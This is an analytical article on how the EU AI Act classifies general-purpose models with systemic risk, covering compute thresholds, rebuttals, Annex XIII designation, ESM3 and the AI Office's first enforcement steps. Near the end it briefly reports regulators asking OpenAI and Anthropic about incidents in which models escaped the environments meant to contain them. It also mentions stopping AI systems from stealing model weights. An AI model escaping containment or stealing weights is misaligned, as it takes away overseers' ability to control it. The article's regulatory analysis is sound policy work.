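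As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted any delegated act under Article 51(3). An act changing the threshold would have replaced the 10^25 figure, which is still in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. An act that only added benchmarks could be a separate regulation that leaves Article 51 unchanged, so the consolidated text alone doesn't rule one out. But there seems to be no public draft of such an act, and no public consultation on one. The consultation of April and May 2025 was about the guidelines.

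The JRC's collection of six external studies is the closest thing to preparatory work. It includes the benchmark proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues and *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study of the compute presumption.

### Does the threshold still pick out the leading models?

More compute usually allows a developer to train a larger model on more data, and such models tend to do better across many tasks. Compute is therefore useful for a first look, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to detect potentially risky models that regulators should hear about and examine more closely, for instance through model evaluations. The paper also advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

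The EU rule uses the compute threshold as more than a first filter. Passing 10^25 FLOP brings the full set of extra duties straight away, and the model is examined more closely only if the provider contests the presumption of systemic risk. Mistakes therefore have more serious consequences, and the threshold can both include models that don't pose systemic risk and miss models that do.

A compute threshold can catch too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The count seems to predate the Commission's guidelines, because its notes refer to ongoing EU discussions about fine-tuned versions, so the true number is probably well above 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Even 103 seems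 too many for a category that is supposed to match "the most advanced" models.

The number of models above the threshold grows because computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it, while the threshold stays fixed. In a separate set of projections, Epoch AI concluded that rules based on compute must either cover a large number of models or have their threshold raised over time. It also warned that its projections probably undercount models once a threshold is far below the leading models, since its records are less likely to include models not considered notable.

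These counts can't show how well training compute predicts capability. When a developer doesn't disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark results. That is reasonable for counting models, but it relies on the same relationship between compute and capability that a test of the EU proxy would need to check.

The threshold can also miss models. Recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose internal figures appear in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credited rapid progress in algorithms.

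According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post citing a clarification from Anthropic, the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. That makes it roughly comparable with the EU's cumulative total, though Anthropic may treat synthetic data differently. A reply points out that the word "most" means the strongest models may have used more.

A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can still exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would be at six times the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators apply a 10^25 threshold to large developers, down from the 10^26 it had called a starting point when it backed a California AI law. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change could bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*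 (2026). This suggests that some Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, since only those would be newly covered.

Leading models exceed the threshold by only a thin margin, though. Anthropic says the Claude models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, and further gains in efficiency could bring a leading model below 10^25. If the compute needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP today would take about 5.6 × 10^24 two years later. By then, leading developers would presumably be using some of the savings to build stronger models, which would raise the legal standard. The relevant figure for the EU test is the compute used by the leading models of the day, which depends on whether spending grows faster than efficiency.

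The EU total counts pre-training and reinforcement learning compute equally, although a given amount may add more capability in one stage than in the other. Kaplan's figures show that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to revise the threshold. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models pass it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a strong model may need less compute. If the Commission moved the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to shorten its list, most of this year's Claude models would lose the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier. If it stays at 10^25, Kumar and Manning's forecast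 implies that the class will include more than a hundred models by the end of 2028. Because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, the Commission has good reason to use its power to add benchmarks.

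## How can a provider show that its model is not among the most advanced?

The provider of a model that passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(2), in the European Commission's current text, requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". If they aren't, and the provider hasn't demonstrated that the model presents no systemic risks, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the arguments.

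In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a provider can show the absence of systemic risk by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model falls under the compute presumption can therefore try to prove that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and benchmark scores are the obvious evidence. Article 52 itself doesn't mention benchmarks or the most advanced models.

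### What the provider sends

The provider has to make its case with the notification, which is due within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It also bears the burden of proof, so if its evidence is weak or ambiguous, the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission expects a compute estimate before the large pre-training run, so a provider that notifies on time often has no model to test. The guidelines therefore allow forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones, and suggest using scaling analyses to produce the forecasts. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains small versions of a model, records their scores and extends the trend. If versions trained with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 30% and 45% on a coding test, and each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding 15 points, the forecast for 10^25 is 60%. The trend may not hold, and reinforcement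 learning after pre-training can add abilities that the small runs don't predict.

The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the data was selected and processed, the training techniques, the input and output types, the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once). These details help the Commission judge whether the scores are believable. For example, a coding score from a test without tools may badly understate the ability of a model that will be able to run its own code and fix the errors.

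Under the guidelines, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". This can hurt a provider whose model doesn't exist yet. Suppose it notifies in March and forecasts 80% on a test where the best current model scores 82%. By the time the model comes out in October, the best score is 91%. The model is two points behind the leader in March and eleven points behind in October. The provider can't wait for the October comparison, because Article 52(2) lets it make this argument only with its notification.

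### How the Commission weighs the evidence

When the Commission assesses the rebuttal, it considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts from a better position than one whose model used 8 × 10^25. It also considers anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, including actual and forecast benchmark scores. The guidelines don't specify how much weight each factor carries.

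The Commission rules out in advance only arguments based on safeguards, whether built or planned, because the underlying risk remains. The provider can still use these safeguards later to meet its duty to mitigate risks.

The Commission wrote this rule for models that do have high-impact capabilities, but the same reasoning should apply to the test scores in a rebuttal. If a model refuses 40 of the 100 questions in a chemistry test and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 54%, although it gets 90% of the questions it attempts right. A provider that submitted the 54% as evidence that the model is weak at chemistry would be relying on a safeguard, the model's refusals. Removing dangerous chemistry from the training data is a harder case because this safeguard also reduces what the model knows. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capabilities, which suggests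 that a provider could rely on such filtering if it lowers the model's capabilities.

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and hear its response. The provider can also see its file, within the limits of confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for that decision.

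### How strong the argument must be

According to paragraph 37 of the guidelines, the Commission will check whether the provider has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, but the phrase matches wording in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that puts extra duties on large online platforms, called "gatekeepers".

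The DMA also uses numerical thresholds as a proxy for vaguer conditions. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position. The law presumes, for example, that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Like an AI provider, a company that meets the thresholds can submit arguments against the presumption with its notification.

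The General Court (2024), which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, interpreted this procedure in *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, didn't dispute that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. ByteDance argued, among other things, that its EU turnover was low and that most of its market value came from China. The Commission rejected the arguments without a fuller investigation, and the Court upheld its decision.

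The judgment doesn't govern the AI Act, but it is the best available guide to what "manifestly" requires because the Commission has adopted the same wording. The Court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, and that mere doubts or prima facie evidence (evidence that looks sufficient at first sight) are not enough. But the company doesn't have to disprove the presumption conclusively.

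The Court also accepted arguments without figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumption, so an AI provider should be able to rely on a narrow training set or an old architecture as well as on scores. It also refused to read the DMA in a way that would make one of its presumptions impossible to rebut. By the same logic, the Commission couldn't treat a high compute figure as decisive, because every provider that needs to rebut the presumption has a high compute figure.

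ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), Advocate General Biondi, the court's adviser in the case, proposed on 15 October 2026 to dismiss the appeal. Biondi kept the General Court's standard and described the arguments it requires as "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The opinion covers only part of the appeal and doesn't bind the judges.

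The General Court had derived its high standard from two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Biondi's opinion also described its use of "exceptionally" as unfortunate. Article 52 of the AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly". If the Court of Justice rests the standard on "manifestly" alone, AI providers could argue that the Commission's guidelines require more than the Act does.

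The procedures differ in other ways too:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the presumption | Past turnover or market value, and user numbers | Training compute, often only planned |
| Time to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| Time for the Commission to decide | 45 working days | No deadline in Article 52 |
| Fuller investigation of a plausible rebuttal | Yes | None in Article 52 |
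| Extra duties during the review | No, they follow designation | Yes, once the model meets the capability condition |

The AI Act's lack of an investigation stage may matter most. In the DMA, "manifestly" sets how strong a company's arguments must be to trigger a market investigation, in which the Commission examines the service more closely. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a blog post on the appeal hearing, reports that every company whose rebuttal led to an investigation avoided designation for the service in question, including Apple for iMessage and Microsoft for Bing. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser without an investigation.

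Under the AI Act, the Commission has to reach a final decision directly from the provider's arguments. It could treat "manifestly calling into question" as sufficient, which would make the rule more generous than the DMA's, where the same showing only leads to further examination. Or it could require the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, the verb used in Article 52, and reject arguments that only cast doubt on the model's status. The wording of paragraph 37 favours the more generous reading, but the guidelines don't address the point directly.

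A provider whose rebuttal fails can go to court, and such challenges sometimes succeed. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's gatekeeper designation for Marketplace but upheld it for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). In the ByteDance case, however, the General Court refused to consider rebuttal evidence that the company hadn't already given the Commission. If the courts take the same approach to AI models, a provider that leaves a useful benchmark out of its rebuttal can't raise it in court.

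### Duties during the review and after it

The extra duties continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal. If the rebuttal succeeds, they end only once the Commission informs the provider. Without this rule, any provider could postpone its duties by filing a weak argument, especially as the Commission has no deadline to answer.

The rule also makes a late rebuttal less worthwhile. A provider that wins after eight months may already have paid for the evaluations, risk assessment and security work it wanted to avoid. Notifying before training starts can avoid this, because the Commission may decide before the model meets the condition, but the provider must then argue from forecasts.

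The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if the information it sent turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection. Suppose the Commission accepts a provider's argument based on a coding score of 62%, and further reinforcement learning raises the score to 80%. The provider would probably have to report the change, because the Commission regards the improved version as the same model.

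The guidelines don't make clear whether the reversal of an accepted rebuttal applies retroactively. After an ordinary rejection, the duties run from the moment the model met the condition, but after a reversal the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests that the duties begin only then. That would be lenient toward a provider that had misled the Commission, although supplying misleading information is a ground for a fine. The Commission can also designate a model later under the Annex XIII criteria, even if it has accepted a rebuttal.

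### A model level with the leaders on half the tests

No rebuttal, pending or decided, appears to be public as of early December 2026. Providers may have filed some without the public knowing, because they send their notifications through a confidential platform and Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish the arguments. If a provider won, its model would not appear on the public list of systemic-risk models.

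A hypothetical case shows how the rules might work. A developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and had no duty to notify. It now plans another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, and it sends a rebuttal with its notification. The rebuttal contains the current model's scores, forecasts for the finished model, and the published scores of two competing models, A and C, which are the strongest and third strongest on the market.

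| Test | Questions | Current model | Finished model (forecast) | A | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 500 | 62% | 70% | 82% | 74% |
| Science | 200 | 76% | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 100 | 88% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Languages | 1,000 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% |

The compute figure helps the developer's case because it is only 20% above the threshold. The guidelines accept a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, so the true total could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

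The developer would like the Commission to focus on coding and science. It can argue that the mathematics and language tests have become too easy to separate strong models from weak ones, and could support this by showing that an older, clearly inferior model also scores about 88% on both. The guidelines name no benchmarks and don't require a provider to submit all its results, but leaving out the two tied results would be risky because the Commission can reopen an acceptance that rested on substantially incomplete information.

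The result also depends on which models count as the most advanced. The finished model is 12 points behind A in coding and 10 points behind in science, but only 4 points behind C in each. In its answers for companies, the European Commission equates "most advanced" with the state of the art at any given time, which doesn't settle whether the third-best model qualifies.

If C does qualify, the developer's coding test has too few questions to establish a 4-point gap. When two models score 70% and 74% on 500 coding questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500), or about 5.6 points (treating the two results as independent), so the models could be equally good. The science test has only 200 questions, and its margin is about 7.5 points. The coding test would need roughly 970 questions before a 4-point gap exceeded the margin.

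The guidelines don't mention margins of error. Since the burden of proof is on the provider, the Commission could reasonably disregard a gap that might be due to chance. Even a gap that is clearly not due to chance might not be enough, because the guidelines don't state how far behind a model must be before it no longer "matches" a leader.

The developer can't avoid the problem by relying on its current model, which is 12 points behind C in coding. The test in the guidelines is whether the model "does not or will not" have high-impact capabilities, so the version after training counts too. The guidelines set no standard for how accurate a forecast must be. If the coding forecast could be wrong by 5 points either way, the finished model might score 75%, a point above C.

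Test conditions could also distort the comparison. Competitors usually publish scores from their best prompts and tools, while the developer may have run its own model with a plain prompt. Part of the 12-point gap to A might then come from differences in prompts and tools rather than in capability. The guidelines don't require equal conditions or an independent tester, but a careful developer would run all three models itself under the same settings and send the Commission the details.

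If the Commission counts C among the most advanced models, the developer will probably lose, because its forecasts allow for its model equalling C on every test. If it counts only A, the developer has a respectable case based on the two large gaps and the low compute, and the outcome would depend on whether the Commission accepts that the mathematics and language tests are too easy to matter.

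## When can the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold?

The Commission can designate an individual model as having systemic risk even if the model falls outside the compute presumption. Recital 111 of the Act describes these designations as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". The Act sets no minimum compute for designation, so the Commission could designate a general-purpose model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

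### How a designation works

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52 gives the Commission two powers to designate a model. Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), it may designate a model that presents systemic risks but that nobody has notified. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, this covers models whose status nobody knew about as well as models whose providers failed to notify. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

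The Commission may designate a model under Article 52(1) or Article 52(4), but neither requires it to. A provider can ask for a reassessment only if the Commission used Article 52(4). That provision seems the natural basis for designating a model that was always below the threshold, because it and Article 51(1)(b) both refer to Annex XIII.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact at the provider. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission can use its investigative powers.

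Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. This may be a drafting slip, because recital 113 describes alerts as a way to draw attention to models that may belong in the systemic-risk class, and Article 51(1)(b) mentions alerts without restriction. The limit makes little practical difference, since the Commission can use the facts from any alert to designate the model on its own initiative.

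Under the rules on information requests, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel's work requires it, so it isn't limited to public evidence. The Commission can also compare the evaluation results in a provider's technical documentation with the leading models' scores. Ordinary open-source models are exempt from that documentation, but anyone can download them, so the AI Office could run the tests itself.

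A provider that wants its model's designation lifted must wait six months after the decision and then give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account, but it doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Because the reasons must be "new", the provider cannot argue that the Commission's original decision was wrong. It would have to make that argument in court. A better reason would be a change in circumstances, such as a collapse in the number of users or the arrival of much stronger competitors.

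### The seven criteria

Under Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which reproduces the legal text, the Commission "shall take into account" seven criteria. Only one comes with a number.

| Criterion | What the Commission would measure | Number in the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Parameters | How many values the developer adjusted in training | None |
| (b) Training data | Its quality or its size, for example in tokens | None |
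| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or an estimate from cost, time or energy | None |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | The kinds of data the model takes in and produces | None |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability, tools | None |
| (f) Reach | Registered business users established in the EU | 10,000 |
| (g) End-users | Registered end-users | None |

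Parameters are easy to count, but the Commission can learn little from the count alone. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters may do less arithmetic per token than one with 200 billion. Developers have also become better at getting strong results from small models.

For training data, the wording "quality or size" lets the Commission choose between the two. Size is easier to measure, although someone has to decide whether a text that the model saw five times counts once or five times. Quality has no unit, and a token count would not distinguish a data set of 10 trillion tokens full of textbooks and working code from one of the same size full of duplicated web pages.

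Criterion (c) lets the Commission estimate compute from indirect evidence, such as energy use, when a provider does not disclose it, but these estimates can be rough. For example, the Commission might learn that a training run used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.8 × 10^13 joules. At 4 × 10^11 operations per joule, the run took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At twice that efficiency, it took 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model should already have been classified as having systemic risk.

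The fourth criterion covers modalities, the kinds of data a model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. It also directs the Commission to "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The Act contains no such thresholds, but the phrase suggests that a video model would be compared with other video models, which would make it easier for a specialised model to count as one of the most advanced.

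Criterion (e) is the only place in the Act that partly describes what benchmarks should measure. The Commission could give a model 100 unfamiliar tasks and count how many it completes, then check how quickly it improves with examples. It could measure autonomy by how long a task the model can finish without human help. "Scalability" is harder to interpret, since it could mean how many copies a company can run or how much the model gains from extra computing power.

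Tools complicate all of these measurements because a model's capability can depend on the product around it, which another company may have built. For example, a model might solve 45% of a set of programming tasks alone and 70% when it can run its own code.

Under criterion (f), a model with at least 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, but the Commission must still weigh the other criteria before deciding whether to designate it. The Digital Markets Act's presumption uses the same figure but is much harder to meet because it also requires tens of millions of end-users.

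The count also depends on how "made available to" is read. If a cloud platform with 50,000 business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue but only 200 of them try it, the model's provider has arguably made it available to all 50,000. An open model that companies download without registering might have no registered business users, however popular it is.

Criterion (g) has the same difficulty with registration. Unlike criterion (f), it isn't limited to the EU, so a model with 40 million users in Brazil and 50,000 in Europe could score highly on it.

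### When the criteria disagree

Annex XIII does not assign weights to its criteria or set a total that a model must reach. Two hypothetical models, E and F, are both below the compute threshold. E is a small model that its developer distilled from a much stronger one. F is an older assistant built into popular office software.

| Criterion | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Parameters | 30 billion | 120 billion |
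| (b) Training tokens | 10 trillion | 12 trillion |
| (c) Training compute | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text | Text and images |
| (e) Average benchmark score, against 90% for the best model | 88% | 70% |
| (f) EU business users | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| (g) Registered end-users | 200,000 | 30 million |

F has the higher figure or the wider range on six of the seven criteria. Yet E is far closer to the most advanced models, which is the comparison that matters for high-impact capabilities. Weighting the criteria equally would be misleading because some of them overlap. Parameters, data and compute all reflect the scale of training, and two more criteria count users. A distilled model scores low on the first three almost by design.

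The Commission could designate E for its capabilities, F for its impact, or both models, and each decision would have some support in the text. It would have to justify its choice well enough to withstand a court challenge, but a provider can't predict that choice. The 10,000-user presumption makes reach easier to prove than capability, so designating F might be easier to justify, although designating E seems more important.

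Designating F would also raise a legal question. If high-impact capabilities are essential for classification, as Hacker and colleagues argue, the Commission couldn't designate F however many people used it. But Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", and the second half would be pointless if a model always needed the first. Article 52(4), though, still requires a model "presenting systemic risks", and the Act's definition of systemic risk links it to high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have a stronger legal case for designating a popular model that is also fairly close to the frontier.

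The Commission could settle some of these questions in advance, because it can specify and update the criteria by delegated act. In February 2026, however, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document that listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized". A review of the compute threshold remained a priority, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

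### Counting a model's users

The JRC published a study of reach that contains the most detailed proposal for any of the seven criteria. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot or sending it a document. People who only read an article that a model wrote don't count. If they did, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

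Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A model that leans slightly against one political party, or tends to describe nurses as women, has a negligible effect in one conversation, but millions of conversations might shift what a society believes. They expect such harms to be less severe than those of dangerous capabilities, since reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms are almost certainly already occurring. They support this last claim with examples but don't measure any model's effect on its users.

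Their method starts with three monthly counts for each model:

- registered users of a chat interface or app who sent more than N requests
- unique IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that sent more than N requests without registering
- users who made more than N requests through an API, the channel that lets other software call the model

N should be above one, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users.

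API counts can understate how many people use a model, because one API user may be a company whose own product serves a million people. The proposed solution is to make that company report its users too. Suppose a developer's chat app has 1.2 million registered users in the EU and 100,000 unregistered ones, and its API has 5,000 users. One of the API users is a travel company whose chatbot, built on the same model, has 900,000 users. The developer reports 1,305,000 users and the travel company reports 900,000, for a total of 2,205,000. This total includes the travel company itself as a user and counts people twice if they use both products, but Röttger and colleagues think such double counting would be negligible overall.

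They reject easier ways to estimate a model's monthly users in the EU. Downloads, social media mentions and search volumes show that a model is popular but not how many people use it. Surveys don't work because people know they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model answered them.

Two thresholds would then be needed. The first would determine which companies must report figures. Röttger and colleagues suggest setting it in the thousands of users, which they expect to bring in hundreds of companies. The second would determine when a model's reach is large enough to matter, and their example is millions of users. That is far more than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, though the two figures count different things.

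Nobody knows enough about usage to set either threshold yet. The study therefore recommends collecting reports for several months, then choosing thresholds so that reporting covers, for example, 90% of all users or the 100 largest companies.

The plan fits the Act poorly in two places. It treats companies that only host someone else's model, such as a cloud service that offers Meta's Llama models, as "providers". Under the Act, the provider would normally be Meta, so the Commission might have no power to demand monthly figures from the host. Röttger and colleagues leave that question open. They also expect a model's status to need monthly review as its popularity changes. Under the Act, a designated model stays in the class until the Commission decides otherwise, and its provider can't ask for a reassessment in the first six months.

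They don't take a position on whether the Commission should use reach this way. Doing so would bring in companies with weaker models and could distract from dangerous capabilities. It would also require the regulator to judge political and social bias, which some governments would resent. Some of the extra duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would do little about bias, although a general duty to assess and mitigate risks could cover it.

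### ESM3, a model that works with proteins

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins and predict their structure and function. A user supplies partial information about a protein, such as a fragment of its sequence or a keyword for its function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026), by Taro Qureshi, Jacob Griffith and colleagues, examines whether the Commission could designate ESM3.

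They begin with the danger. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier, including the design of the agent and its weaponisation. Making several steps easier can matter even if none becomes easy. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of seven steps, the chance of completing them all is about 0.8%. Raising four of those chances to 60% doubles it to 1.6%. (These numbers are invented.)

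On the legal criteria, they put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the presumption threshold. Two things count in favour of designation. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an input and output type, which they take as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. Published research also describes ESM3 as a leading model for protein design. They have no figures for its business users or end-users.

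But the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model, and the Act is unclear about whether ESM3 is one. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Another recital illustrates generality with models that handle text, audio, images or video. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict their shapes and label their functions, which might be a wide range of distinct tasks or one task, protein science, done in several ways. The Act doesn't define "significant generality", so it leaves open whether generality within a single field is enough.

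The Commission's guidelines strongly suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. It fails the language part of their indicative test, which the Commission's FAQ repeats, because it neither reads nor writes human language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate the model under Article 51(1)(b) and revise its guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model needn't be general-purpose to be classified as having systemic risk, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

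Their reading of the gap seems right, but the case for designating ESM3 under the current law is weaker than it looks, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences in a list of factors for models that are already general-purpose. The mention fits a chatbot that can also process DNA just as well as a model that handles only proteins.

The compute figure is doubtful too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* assigns the 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through that data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. It would need about 165 passes to reach the stated total, while the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need between two and three. The figure therefore probably belongs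 to the largest version, and the smallest may not reach the guidelines' mark of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models.

This matters because the argument relies on both the smallest and largest versions. Anyone can download the smallest, which makes it easy to misuse, but the largest should have the strongest capabilities, and users can reach it only through an API with safety filters. The risk ratings are also subjective, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. They group practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, into a single step. They cite some researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and others who expect AI to help attackers considerably.

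A designation would also come late for the open version. It could make the provider assess the risks and restrict future releases, but it wouldn't affect copies already downloaded. Settling the question matters more for the next generation of such models, and a change to the guidelines or the Act would help more with those than one contested decision about ESM3.

### What the Commission has done so far

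The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from the requests that the Office expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's company, Prighter, saw the process as a representative of AI providers in the EU.

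Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (1 September 2026) put the number of companies in the dozens.

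These requests concern compliance with existing duties. They could still help the Commission find candidates for designation, but that requires staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, so the unit had about one person per model before considering any below that threshold. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers that could bring in tips about overlooked models.

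The Commission appointed the members of the scientific panel in June 2026, and they met Virkkunen in a special meeting on 9 October. They then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped from the environments meant to contain them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every such case, state whether it affected the EU and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair.

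At the regular meeting on 23 November, the first in person, the panel's members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In its account, the Commission describes alerts as part of the panel's role but doesn't report that the panel has sent any.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a qualified alert or a designation. Alerts could still have been issued, because Article 90 doesn't require the panel or the Commission to publish them. An unrecorded designation is less likely, since a designated model belongs on the public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires.

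That list doesn't appear to exist either, sixteen months after the chapter began to apply. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first version. It lets the Commission protect trade secrets, which might justify leaving out details about a model but hardly explains why there is no list. The AI Office must have some working list, because it knew which providers to ask about Article 55. In September the Commission also declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

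In November several civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. As Uuk reports, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including compute figures and evaluation results. The Commission has even less information about models below the threshold, because their providers normally don't have to notify it of anything.

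## What would a benchmark test for high-impact capabilities look like?

The most detailed public design for such a test appears to be by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. The design is not Commission policy, and its numbers are only illustrative.

The regulator picks a set of benchmarks and combines each model's scores into a single number, the capability index. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its index reaches that of a reference model. The worked example uses four benchmarks and 33 models, with GPT-4o as the reference model.

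### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five rules for which benchmarks to include:

- The field generally accepts the benchmark. Signs of this are more than 100 citations, or developers using it to compare leading models.
- It measures general skills, or adds a skill that the other benchmarks miss.
- Models haven't saturated it. A benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its ceiling.
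- All the questions are public and in a format that is easy to use, at least if providers have to run the test themselves.
- It costs no more than about $1,000 to run, and one skilled person can set it up and run it within three days.

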